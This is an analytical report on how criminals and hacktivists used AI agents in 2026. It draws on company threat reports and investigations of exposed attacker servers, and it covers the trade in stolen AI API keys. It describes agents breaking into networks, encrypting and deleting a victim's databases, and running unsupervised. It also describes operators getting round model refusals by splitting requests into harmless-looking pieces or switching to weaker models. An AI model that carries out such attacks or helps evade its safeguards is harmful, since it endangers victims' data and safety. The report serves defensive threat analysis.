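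The affiliates gave the agents broad goals, such as finding out what a stolen credential gave access to or fetching a certain kind of data from a list of companies. The agents examined the network, wrote and ran scripts, summarised the results and tried again until they had finished. Anthropic notes that the operators often didn't understand the networks they were stealing from. People still mostly decided whom to attack and how to make money from the data. The affiliates also used phone calls to trick employees into giving them access, though Anthropic doesn't say whether people or software made the calls.

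The attacks were fast and damaging. One operator went from a single stolen key to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, and attackers reached the records of tens of millions of an airline's passengers. Using agents did not make the operators careful. frkoo left exposed a server's address and the credentials for several Telegram accounts, and gave the card shop a web address that imitated the French national police.

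It is less clear how closely the affiliates worked together. Anthropic describes no administrator like LockBit's and no division of the proceeds. It infers a common operation from their similar methods and aims. This inference may be weaker now that AI agents exist, because two strangers who give the same model the same goal could easily end up with similar methods. However, Anthropic reports that attackers used one stolen AI key for about three weeks, and its wording suggests that more than one operator benefited. If so, the affiliates shared at least some of what they stole.

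The case is also relevant to whether a gang leader with agents would still want affiliates. In Anthropic's account, each affiliate had agents and could do alone what used to take several specialists. Nobody replaced the affiliates with copies of an agent. Affiliates like these have less need for a group's software or skills, but they may still benefit from its reputation, since victims are more likely to pay a group they have read about in the news.

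### Cheaper attacks and more victims

Anthropic argues that autonomy lowers the cost of an attack but leaves the possible takings much the same, so attackers can profit from victims who were previously not worth attacking. As a hypothetical example, suppose that breaking into a small firm takes skilled work worth $5,000, and that one firm in ten pays a ransom of $30,000. The attacker takes in an average of $3,000 per attack and so loses $2,000. If an agent does the work for $500, the attacker makes an average profit of $2,500.

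The takings may fall, though. If thousands of small firms lose their data, stolen records will sell for less, and victims may get used to refusing to pay. More victims also give more police forces a reason to look for the attacker, and using an agent doesn't reduce that risk.

Some criminals want better models than they can buy. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking group, had earlier stolen data from hotel booking and payment companies and sought between 1.5 and 2.5 million dollars for one set of data. In 2026 it attacked about thirty AI companies in roughly four days. Its stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and according to Anthropic they all failed.

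### A hacktivist working alone

GTG-50029 was a single French speaker who attacked European political parties, media, think tanks and their software suppliers in spring 2026. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the hacktivist had breached at least 14. According to Clubic's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations*, which draws on reporting by Le Monde, most of the targets were French and leaned to the far right. They included a political training institute, several news sites and a forum connected with a podcast.

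The hacktivist ran a team of agents that scouted targets, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. An organised group would normally divide this work among several people.

| Kind of work | What one person did with agents |
|---|---|
| Research | Found an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and built and tested a way to use it in one session |
| Break-ins | Entered at least 14 organisations, and tampered with one victim's backups, presumably so that restoring them would let the attacker back in |
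| Theft | Took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform, including people's political opinions, and also donor lists, a mailbox of 15,000 messages and students' applications, some from minors |
| Software engineering | Built "fafsearch", a search engine that linked the stolen files with tens of millions of records from other breaches |
| Publication | Set up anonymous websites where visitors could look up people connected with the movement by name |

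Anthropic thinks a campaign like this would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. But talented individuals broke into organisations alone before AI agents existed, and Anthropic couldn't measure what this one could have done without AI. The search engine is stronger evidence of uplift than the break-ins. People who are good at breaking into websites usually aren't also good at matching health identifiers and phone numbers across dozens of stolen databases, and few would spend months learning how.

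Outside reporting supports parts of Anthropic's account. Clubic reports that the far-right magazine Frontières disabled comments on its website after the hacktivist planted a tracking program there. The magazine's founder said he had found no sign that anyone had accessed its subscriber list or payment data. Paquette (2026), in *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite*, reports that the hacktivist also used at least one Chinese AI to collect and sort personal data, so Anthropic probably saw only part of the operation.

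The motive is not entirely clear. Clubic mentions a possible link to Fafwatch, an anarchist-linked site that lists far-right TikTok accounts. But hacktivists usually want credit, and nobody claimed the break-ins. Some of the data has also turned up on a service that resells personal information. The hacktivist may have sold it, or somebody else may have copied it from the leak sites.

### The 832 banned accounts

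All these cases are unusual, as Anthropic acknowledges. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) gives a broader picture, covering 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail on record to compare with ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, so the sample is not random. ATT&CK lists hundreds of techniques under 14 tactics, which are attackers' aims at each stage, such as getting in or avoiding detection. The study made 13,873 observations of these techniques across the 832 accounts.

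Guru and colleagues then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

- Threat, up to 35 points, for how clear the user's bad intentions are, how skilled the user seems, and what the user does to avoid detection.
- Vulnerability, up to 35 points, for how much the model could help with the harm the user asked for. Tools that can act by themselves, such as Claude Code, get more points than a chat window.
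- Impact, up to 30 points, for the harm that followed or could have followed.

Security workers often multiply such factors, because an attack fails if any one of them is missing. Guru and colleagues add them instead. Someone who has built working malware but has no known victim might score 30, 30 and 0. Multiplying these gives zero, but adding them gives 60, and investigators would want to know about that person. The sum measures how worried a defender should be, but it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

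The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may account for some of the rise. A hypothetical example shows that better detection could explain all of it. Suppose that 330 of every 1,000 malicious users are risky throughout the year. In the first half, the company catches 10% of all malicious users, so 33 of every 100 it catches are risky, or 33%. In the second half, new software catches 26% of the risky users but still only 10% of the others. The company now catches 86 risky users among 153, or 56%, although the share of malicious users who are risky hasn't changed.

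Detection probably did improve in roughly this way. After the extortion campaign of 2025, Anthropic began to develop a classifier for that kind of activity, and the second half of the study began soon afterwards. However, Guru and colleagues also found a modest change in what users asked for. Requests for help listing the accounts on a victim's network rose by 8.9%, and those for automated copying of data by 6.2%, while requests for building tools fell by 12%. This fits a real move from preparation to attack, but better detection of active intruders would produce the same pattern. The rise is probably partly real, but the published figures can't show how much of it is.

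The number of techniques an account used was a poor guide to its risk. The median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. Technical skill was little better, with a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. GTG-1002, the suspected Chinese state group, had the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more.

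Guru and colleagues conclude that the most dangerous users are distinguished by orchestration: they build software around the model so that agents link one stage of an attack to the next without waiting for a person. This is plausible, but the study's evidence for it is weaker than its evidence that technique counts matter little. ATT&CK has no category for orchestration, so Guru and colleagues could not count how many of the 832 accounts did it or compare those accounts' scores with the others'. Their argument rests mainly on one group, GTG-1002, which Anthropic had investigated with unusual care.

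Fifty-four accounts used the model for lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others inside a victim's network. Their risk scores averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts, and no other technique was as good a marker of risk. But the scoring gives such activities a high weight, which may partly explain the link.

### Why Anthropic and OpenAI describe AI's role differently

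In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that AI had carried out or orchestrated most of the operations in its report. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published eleven months earlier, was much less alarming. It said that the attackers OpenAI had banned were repeatedly building AI into their existing ways of working, and that OpenAI had found no evidence that its models had given them new offensive capabilities.

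In one of OpenAI's cases, the operator of accounts apparently affiliated with Russian-speaking criminal groups wanted programs that would steal passwords and control other people's computers. ChatGPT refused direct requests, so the operator asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI reported that nobody had used its models to run these programs, but said it could not check what happened outside its service. It also said the operator had learned nothing from ChatGPT that wasn't already public, though it could not say how much time the help had saved.

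The models improved a good deal in those eleven months, which explains some of the difference but not all of it. Anthropic had described the extortion campaign two months before OpenAI's report came out, and had also detected GTG-1002 by then. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), published in February, still found that attackers typically combine AI with more traditional tools such as websites and social media accounts.

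The two companies also looked at different people. The eight case studies in OpenAI's February report concern scams, covert influence operations and one case of "virtual targeting". In August 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*, OpenAI banned the accounts of a network in Poipet, Cambodia, that ran romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. A gang like this needs convincing messages, which a chatbot can write well enough without being an agent. By contrast, 80% of the accounts Guru and colleagues studied had misused Claude Code, which runs commands itself.

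How much of an attack an AI company can see depends partly on which product the attacker uses. If a criminal asks a chatbot for a program and runs it himself, the company sees a request for code, but if he asks a coding agent to run the program against a victim, the company may see the attack. OpenAI's finding that its models executed nothing may therefore partly reflect which service those criminals used. However, one of the Chinese groups that Google described did use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

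Much of the remaining difference between OpenAI's and Anthropic's conclusions comes from their definitions. OpenAI asked whether its models let attackers do something new, while Anthropic's test is uplift, which includes speed and scale. If an affiliate uses a stolen key to take over a victim's cloud systems in three hours, little has changed by OpenAI's test because the method is old, but the attack shows considerable uplift by Anthropic's test if a team would have needed a week. Anthropic agrees that its cases relied on familiar methods, and The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) makes the same point in the subheading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones".

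Anthropic's word "majority" also refers only to the operations in one report, which describes about half a dozen cyber groups in detail, so it could mean as few as four groups. Among the 832 accounts, about 69% of users had the model help them build attack tools or other capabilities, and only 6.5% used it for lateral movement. Until early 2026, then, OpenAI's description fitted the typical attacker better, even among Anthropic's own users. Anthropic's description fits the most capable attackers, who matter more for judging what agents can do.

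### What the companies can't see or may not want to tell

No company has published what share of malicious users let agents carry out attacks, so the reported cases don't show how common agent-run crime is. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that Anthropic's September report gives no overall numbers for the misuse it detects. The 832 accounts don't fill this gap, because they were selected from a larger group whose size Guru and colleagues don't state.

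Attackers' own words can also mislead investigators. In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian influence operation that ran a fake think tank in Latin America. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, the operators had ChatGPT look for incidents they could falsely take credit for. Criminals have similar reasons to boast. The ShinyHunters affiliates said they could control electric car chargers in customers' homes, which Anthropic reports only as a claim.

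AI companies also have an interest in how their reports make them look. LeCun accused Anthropic of using its report on GTG-1002 to frighten people, but a company may also want its safeguards to appear effective. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to commit them, a flattering figure that outsiders can't easily check.

Companies would often find it easier not to publish their findings. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, pointed out that the public knows about Anthropic's cases only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed them. He warned that companies will stop sharing such findings if nobody encourages or requires them to. If he is right, a company that has published few cases may have few criminals among its users, or it may not be looking for them.

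The largest gap in the companies' reports concerns criminals and hacktivists who run open-weight models themselves. The reports can't show whether such people are rare or already more numerous than the ones who get caught. Investigators can find them only through traces in victims' networks or through a server left exposed, as frkoo's was.

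## What investigators found on attackers' servers and victims' networks

An AI company can see what a user asks its model to do, but often not what happened to the victim. Investigators usually start with the logs of a breached network, or with an attacker's server whose files were carelessly left open to the internet. Such a server may hold the attacker's tools, target lists, stolen data and command history. It may also show whether the attacker used a commercial model, an open-weight model on a private machine or both, so investigators can detect operators whom no AI company would have noticed.

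GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae, a security company, examined logs from hacked companies and thought the attackers had probably used AI. It then examined a server that attacks had come from and found ARTEX, a free agent framework for testing a network's defences. According to Mynavi News' *日本企業へのサイバー攻撃に中国発AIツール「ARTEX」悪用、標的は約20社* (2026), the attackers used the server to target about 20 companies, nearly all of them Japanese and nine of them in the same industry. The attackers did not necessarily get into every company. Eight of the companies that GMO identified as targets announced data leaks in September or October 2026.

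JPCERT/CC, Japan's centre for coordinating responses to cyberattacks, then looked for more such servers with foreign security companies. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that they found about 1,000 that had been online since October, most of them hosting ARTEX or similar software. Honest testers use the same software, so its presence doesn't prove a crime, but these servers appeared to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal settings files.

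Investigators often lack the operator's instructions to the model, which AI companies have. An agent's commands show what it did, but without the instructions it can be hard to tell whether the operator asked for it. Exposed servers also belong to people who made a mistake, so they are probably a poor guide to how careful attackers work.

### JadePuffer

On 1 July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an attacker it calls JadePuffer and assessed the case as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model ran from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports that the agent broke into an internet-connected server through a known flaw in Langflow, a program for building AI applications. Clark, Sysdig's director of threat research, mentions text planted for the agent to read, which suggests that the server was a decoy like the one Symantec used, though he doesn't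 call it that. The real target was another organisation's database server.

On the Langflow server, the agent searched for passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and keys to AI services, copied Langflow's database and looked for other machines on the internal network. It also set up a job that contacted the attacker's server every half hour. It then logged in to the database server as administrator, using credentials that Sysdig had not seen it steal. There it encrypted 1,342 configuration records, deleted the originals, left a ransom note and finally deleted whole databases. Sysdig counted more than 600 separate pieces of code in the operation.

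Sysdig thought a language model was running the attack partly because the code was full of comments explaining each step, including which databases would be most profitable to attack. People rarely annotate commands they will run only once, but language models routinely do. However, the comments are evidence only that a model wrote the code, and a person could have run it by hand.

The timing is better evidence. The agent created an administrator account but could not log in to it. Thirty-one seconds after the failed login, it sent 15 lines of code that dealt with the likely cause, deleted the faulty account and created one that worked. An ordinary script can retry faster than that, but only in ways its author foresaw, and a person can seldom work out an unexpected fault in half a minute. The agent also acted on the planted text in a way that required understanding it, in sessions weeks apart.

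The attack was a poor way to make money. The agent generated a random encryption key, printed it once and neither saved nor sent it. Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the records even by paying. But the key may survive in the operator's logs, because the agent corrected its errors and so evidently received the output of its other commands. As for the deleted databases, a comment in the code claimed that the data was already backed up on another server, but Sysdig found no evidence of any copy.

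The payment address appears as an example in Bitcoin's developer documentation, so a model could have reproduced it from its training data. But it is also a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins, and whoever controls it moves every deposit out immediately. Either the model supplied the address itself and any ransom would have gone to a stranger, or the operator uses that wallet. Clark could not tell which, because he had no access to the agent's instructions.

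He later qualified the claim of autonomy, explaining that a person had set up the infrastructure, found the first credentials and chosen the victim, according to ITPro's *It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading*. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) quotes Aaron Walton, an analyst at the security company Expel, complaining that people were using JadePuffer, Sysdig's name for the operator, as a name for the agent, and so losing sight of the person responsible. Walton thought the operator was an amateur who had let a model encrypt a system without making sure that anyone could decrypt it or pay him.

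Walton assumed that the Bitcoin address was not the operator's, though Sysdig left that open. His main point is still right, but the stronger claim has already spread without that qualification. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes JadePuffer as a ransomware operation "performed entirely by an LLM". This fairly describes the break-in and the damage, but it leaves out the preparation and the choice of victim.

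Happe and colleagues also argue that responsibility for an agent's attack is hard to assign, because it is spread across users, toolmakers and others, and because nobody can fully predict or explain an agent's actions. That is less of a problem here, because somebody picked the victim and started the agent. That person is responsible even if he didn't foresee that it would delete the databases.

### A credential theft built and launched in under six hours

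In September 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described a theft that Mandiant had traced from a victim's cloud systems. CyberInsider dates the break-in to the second quarter of the year. The attacker, who Google suspects was after money, got into one organisation's cloud and from there used agents to steal thousands of credentials belonging to other parties.

The attacker's tools were simple. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* lists a coding chatbot, a prompt and instructions for the agents, including text files that served as playbooks. ITPro reports that he used them to plan, build and run the whole campaign in under six hours. The agents managed the scans, dealt with errors and switched between network addresses without him. Because the traffic came from the first victim's addresses, it looked legitimate to the organisations receiving it.

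Collecting thousands of credentials in a few hours is not remarkable in itself, because ordinary scanning programs can also work through long lists of targets. The agents mostly saved the time a programmer would have spent writing and repairing the system. That saving is hard to measure because the attacker had prepared the playbooks beforehand, and the published figure doesn't show how long he spent writing them or how many earlier attempts had failed.

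The theft is therefore good evidence that one person can set up a large operation in an afternoon, but weak evidence about long unsupervised runs, because the agents had to run for less than a working day. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, concluded from the theft that criminals will favour attacks too fast for defenders to respond to (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). If he is right, many criminals will have little use for an agent that can work alone for months.

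### Forty-four agents against Japanese organisations

In October 2026 the security company TrendAI examined three exposed servers whose users had attacked organisations in Japan. AI had a different role on each. The comparison is useful because the investigators looked at all three in the same way and did not choose only the most dramatic one.

One server ran CyberStrikeAI, a free framework for security testing. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) describes how the framework divided the work among 44 agents, which scouted targets, looked for weaknesses and tested them, broke in, kept their access, copied data and wrote reports. The system could also produce forms and fake login pages in Japanese. In a short period in October, it tested at least 19 organisations for weaknesses, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator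 also targeted organisations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

According to Mynavi News' *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), TrendAI confirmed serious breaches at only some of the targets, and for many it found no evidence that the attackers had got in or taken anything. The framework still produced a report on each organisation in the same format, with an index of the evidence. Presumably a person was going to read these reports and decide what to do next, so the automation seems to have stopped at that point.

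People led the other two operations. In one, over 24 days in August and September, the attacker used a model to plan and build tools. He stole land records, commercial records and email from a mapping server that still had its default login, and he targeted AI services to get their computing power cheaply. In the other, an experienced attacker ran at least six campaigns between January and October, and AI apparently only helped write his scripts. TrendAI inferred the use of AI from the style of the code and had no direct evidence.

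The evidence doesn't support ranking these three by danger according to how much the agents did. The best-documented theft was from the mapping server, which a person attacked with some help from a model. TrendAI commented that "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", but that attackers can now try more doors at once.

The operators all worked in simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China and Singapore. TrendAI warned that this doesn't establish where they live or whom they work for, and found no evidence that they were the same person. Unlike an AI company reporting on its own model, TrendAI also didn't know which models they had used.

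### BOSSAI

The security company Acronis found a misconfigured server with more than 90,000 files on it, including chat histories, attack tools, victims' data and about 9 gigabytes of logs. The files came from a single operator who was using a system called BOSSAI against hundreds of organisations in 11 countries. Cybernews' *Single hacker uses 12 AI agents to launch global cyberattacks* reports 12 agents and describes the operator as Taiwanese. In Taipei he obtained heart readings, ambulance video and vital signs from a fire department's patient-care system, and case records from the emergency dispatch service. His agents gathered roughly 207,000 household phone records in Mexico and listed 489 targets at 45 Thai universities, three of which lost data.

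Some agents wrote code, some scanned websites and others carried out attacks. Their operator gave them tasks and followed their progress through the messaging apps WeChat and LINE, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. Reusable instructions carried methods and details of targets from one campaign to the next. The agents could choose and use several tools without asking for his approval, within the permissions he had set.

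But the agents did not communicate with one another. The operator coordinated their work, which limits how far such a system can grow. Suppose that each of 12 agents needs ten minutes of his attention every two hours. Together they take up all 120 minutes, so he can't add a thirteenth agent or sleep while they run. He could write software to pass results from one agent to the next, as GTG-1002's operators did, but then nobody would notice when an agent passed on a mistake.

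Commercial models helped him build the system but refused requests to find or exploit weaknesses. Chinese open models refused too, so he turned to weaker models run on rented graphics processors. The refusals made a difference here, whereas the Chinese officials whom OpenAI banned had other models available and apparently went ahead without trouble. But the refusals did not stop him, and Acronis could not know how much more he would have taken with a better model.

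His motive is uncertain. Acronis's researchers wrote of espionage, while Cybernews presumes he meant to make money from the data. Acronis thinks the activity looks like that of a state-backed group even though one person carried it out. If Acronis is right, this is further reason not to treat a wide range of foreign targets and a complicated set of tools as signs of a government.

### exploit_agent

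Google based its November announcement that attackers had crossed a threshold mainly on a system called exploit_agent, which uses software makers' published fixes to find ways into websites that haven't installed them. Anyone can compare the old version of a program with the new one and work out what was wrong, and many websites install fixes late or never.

exploit_agent automates this. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* describes a system that ran round the clock, comparing versions of popular website software, writing an attack and launching it at sites that still used the old version, without waiting for approval. It was connected to several commercial models and to others on the operator's own computers. Losing one supplier would therefore not have stopped it.

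The server also held data stolen from victims and scripts for use after a break-in. Some of the scripts scouted a network or guessed passwords, and one planted hidden back doors. Another removed back doors that rival attackers had left, presumably to give the operator sole access to the site.

It is less clear how well the automatic part worked. NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many victims there were or establish that an attack written by exploit_agent had produced the stolen data, so the operator may have taken some or all of it by other means. A note in the settings file, quoted in Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), says the keys for the commercial models were for an "exploit_agent pilot", which suggests that he was still testing the system.

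Kelli Vanderlee of Google told Information Age that the case was the first Google had identified in which an attacker used models to automate finding a flaw, writing the attack and using it to get into organisations. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, described a system "set up to go" from a published fix to an attempted break-in without a person steering each step. Costello's wording fits the public evidence better because it describes the software's purpose without implying how often it succeeded.

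Google's view of AI attacks had changed quickly. As recently as March 2026, its Mandiant unit had written that it didn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI.

### Failed attacks and recognisable traces

Agents left identifiable traces in several of these cases. Google found that the attack frameworks now in use "trade stealth for velocity", leaving patterns in network traffic and code that defenders can learn to recognise. JadePuffer's agent explained its aims in its comments, and Clark suggests that defenders could use such comments to detect attacks and judge their purpose. Google expects the frameworks to become stealthier as the models behind them improve.

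Many of the attacks that models write also don't work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language behind many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online and failed. Defenders wasted time testing each one. An operator who relies on a model to write attacks has the same problem, unless the agent can try them out on victims at almost no cost.

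Vanderlee expects wider reach to make up for lower success rates. In a hypothetical case, an attacker who picks 200 targets by hand and gets into 10% of them has 20 victims, while an agent that tries 20,000 and gets into 0.5% has 100. The agent gets more victims as long as the number of targets grows by a larger factor than the success rate falls.

More attempts also leave more traces. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading investigators to the attacker's server, the chance that they have found it is about 2% after 200 attempts and about 86% after 20,000. This matters more to spies, who need to stay unnoticed, than to a criminal who rents a new server every week.

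This evidence probably makes these weaknesses look worse than they generally are. Investigators found exploit_agent, BOSSAI and the Japanese campaigns because the operators had left their servers open. Operators who protect their servers and remove the comments from their code may be running the same kind of system with fewer mistakes, and would be missing from this section.

### Testing the words "fully autonomous"

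People use "fully autonomous" to mean that an agent carries out many steps without approval, chooses its own aim, keeps what it earns, or continues to run after its operator has gone. An agent can do one of these without the others, and the evidence differs for each.

| Case | What ran unattended | What people did | Who would have profited | If the operator had disappeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
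| JadePuffer | Search, break-in, encryption, deletion, ransom note | Infrastructure, first credentials, choice of victim | The operator, or a stranger if the model supplied the address | Unknown |
| Six-hour theft | Building the system, scanning, collecting credentials, fixing errors | First break-in, prompt, playbooks | Presumably the operator | It could have run until the victim shut it out |
| CyberStrikeAI in Japan | Every stage from scouting to reports | Presumably the choice of targets and the use of the reports | Unknown | It might have gone on writing reports for nobody |
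| BOSSAI | Individual tasks, some without approval | Assigning tasks, passing results between agents | Unknown, presumably the operator | It would probably have stalled |
| exploit_agent | Finding flaws, writing and launching attacks | Kind of target, models, access keys | Presumably the operator | It might have run until a key or the server expired |

The claim is well supported in the first sense. JadePuffer's agent carried out hundreds of steps and recovered from errors in seconds, and exploit_agent attacked without waiting for approval. Once the attacks had started, the operators of both were close to observers on Feng and colleagues' scale. BOSSAI's operator was far more involved, even though he had removed the approval prompts from several tools. Happe and colleagues point out that such prompts protect honest users against accidents but do nothing against a criminal, who can approve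 everything.

No case shows an agent choosing its own aim. The closest is exploit_agent, which chose individual websites, but the records suggest that its operator preferred French sites in media, entertainment and education. A person also chose the victims of JadePuffer and the six-hour theft, at least at the start. An agent that picks a thousand websites from a category is making choices, but only within a category that a person has set.

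No case shows an agent keeping money for its own use. JadePuffer is unusual because perhaps nobody could have collected the ransom. If the model supplied the wallet address, any payment would have gone to whoever owns that wallet, but because of a mistake, not because the agent planned to profit.

The agent in the JadePuffer attack destroyed the victim's databases without keeping a copy, and it is unclear whether its operator told it to. An extortionist wants the victim to believe that paying will bring the data back, so an operator who understood the attack probably would not have wanted this. If he had not ordered the deletion, it might count as a control incident under the test used by NIST, NSA and CISA, even though it happened during a crime. If he had told the agent to destroy everything, it followed his instructions and he was careless. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without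 seeing the instructions, but in either case a person started the attack.

exploit_agent comes closest to an agent that could outlast its operator. It worked continuously, needed no approval and did not depend on one company's model. If the police had arrested its owner and missed the server, it might have gone on attacking websites for weeks. It would still have been following his instructions, so it would not have become a rogue agent by going astray, but nobody would have been supervising it. Somebody would have had to keep paying for the server and the commercial models, unless those bills were paid in advance or the local models were good enough alone.

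An agent could in principle remove that last dependence by stealing the AI access or computing power it needs. JadePuffer's agent searched for keys to AI services, and the agent that Symantec described was built to do the same, but Clark doesn't report that JadePuffer's agent used any stolen key to run itself. The person who attacked the Japanese mapping server also sought AI computing power, but for his own work.

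An AI company would struggle to tell whether an unattended agent still has an owner, but investigators could find out from an exposed server, because its logs can show when a person last logged in and whether anyone has fetched the stolen data. If someone had kept paying the bills for months without doing either, that person might be helping the agent rather than directing it.

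## The trade in stolen AI access and attack software

Thieves sell access to commercial AI models, so someone who wants to run an agent on another person's account can buy access instead of stealing the login. Other sellers offer software that carries out attacks. This market lets people help one another without agreeing on anything. i-Soon's clients had to deal with the company directly, and LockBit's affiliates had to trust its leaders. But a student who wants a cheap chatbot, a ransomware gang and an intelligence contractor could all buy from the same reseller without knowing about one another, and the reseller doesn't need to know what they do with the access.

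### How stolen access reaches a buyer

A company that builds software on a commercial model gets an API key, a long string of characters that its programs send with each request. The AI provider charges the key's owner by the token, a piece of text such as a short word or part of a longer one. (Login tokens are something different.) Anyone who copies the key can also send requests, and the owner pays for them. The security company Sysdig says it coined the name for this, LLMjacking, in May 2024, according to IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*

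Some owners publish their keys by mistake. The Hacker News' *Thousands of Public Google Cloud API Keys Exposed with Gemini Access* (2026) reports that the security company Truffle Security found 2,863 working Google keys on public websites. Google's earlier guidance had treated these keys as safe to share because they only identified a project for billing. When a project's owner switched on Google's Gemini model, the same keys also gave access to the model. Thieves also break into companies' cloud accounts, even when the company doesn't use AI. In several of Google's cases, the thief switched on the AI service, according to Infor.pl's *Ktoś używa AI na koszt twojej firmy. Ekspert Google ostrzega przed LLMjackingiem* (2026).

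Anthropic describes a chain in which thieves pass stolen keys to brokers, who pass them to resellers. The resellers add new keys as the old ones run out, and some of their users carry out attacks. Google calls these resellers "LLM Mixers". Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients* explains that a customer's request goes to the reseller's server, which forwards it to the model with a stolen key and sends back the answer. The customer pays the reseller a subscription, while the key's owner pays for the tokens.

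Different groups often handle different parts of the trade. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that Google saw two groups coordinate in one investigation, where the attackers pooled stolen logins, metered customers' use and hid where requests came from. In a campaign Pillar Security named Operation Bizarre Bazaar, one actor searched for AI services that their owners had left open, another tested them, and a marketplace, silver.inc, resold access to more than 30 providers. Techzine's *first large scale llmjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions, about 972 a day. Scanning programs alone can produce such numbers, so they don't indicate how many people took part.

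Requests from customers who buy stolen access sometimes appear in a victim's records. In May 2026 a thief who had taken over a cloud account sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. They varied in length and went to several models, and the security company CrowdStrike thought many came from customers, according to Business Standard's *LLMJacking*.

Some of the access on sale isn't stolen, and some buyers have no interest in crime. ITPro's *Cyber criminals are selling discount AI tokens on underground forums* describes sellers who resell free sign-up bonuses and startup credits. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* reports that developers in China, where AI companies restrict or don't offer many American models, can buy Claude tokens through intermediaries for as little as a tenth of the usual price. These customers would keep some resellers in business even without attackers, and their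 traffic makes attackers' requests harder to notice.

There is less evidence that well-known attackers buy from this market. Anthropic says attackers steal keys or buy them from brokers, but in its detailed cases they mostly stole their own. Google's John Hultquist said both state-backed groups and criminals run their own models on companies' hacked servers, which is also theft. It is therefore unclear whether governments' hackers buy from resellers.

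### What access costs

Resellers charge much less than AI companies. The security company Bitsight studied 16 underground forums from February to August 2026. One reseller it found, CloseRouter, offered the open-weight model GLM for $0.053 per million input tokens, 95% less than the official price of $1.12, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (2026). The identity-security company Okta found discounts of 70% to 90% on subscriptions in *Inside the underground market for AI access* (2026). Google's researchers found discounts of up to 97% on access to Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's models, according to 龙's *黑客盯上AI“金矿*, an account of an interview with Hultquist.

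Such discounts matter more for agents than for chatbots because an agent rereads the record of its work at almost every step. Reading 500 million tokens in a month would cost an agent $560 at GLM's official price and $26.50 at CloseRouter's. The difference would hardly matter to a gang that saves tens of thousands of dollars in wages, but it might matter to a hobbyist or to an agent that had to pay its own bills.

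Google reported in September that the average price of stolen AI accounts on underground forums had more than doubled during 2026, while the numbers of buyers and sellers both rose sharply. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度* attributes this to the cost of the powerful models that attackers need, and lists accounts for Claude, Gemini and the coding tools Cursor Pro and Devin as the most wanted.

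The average may also have risen because sellers now offer better accounts. Jamie Collier, an adviser at Google, said that private accounts are worth little on the forums but company accounts are worth a good deal. If private accounts stayed at $10 and company accounts at $100, the average price would rise from $19 to $40 when company accounts went from one in ten sales to one in three.

Victims can lose much more than the sellers take in. A reseller named Jet Night charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of what it claims are the most advanced models, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google thinks Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), one thief who supplied Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours and left the victim with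 a bill of nearly a million dollars. Jet Night would need about 16,000 customers to earn that much in a month.

### What a stolen key gives an attacker

Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key, run agents with it at the owner's expense, or use it to hide his identity, because the provider's records attribute the activity to the owner. Some of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates switched their attacks to their victims' keys as soon as they had them, and the hacktivist GTG-50029 worked for a month using only stolen keys.

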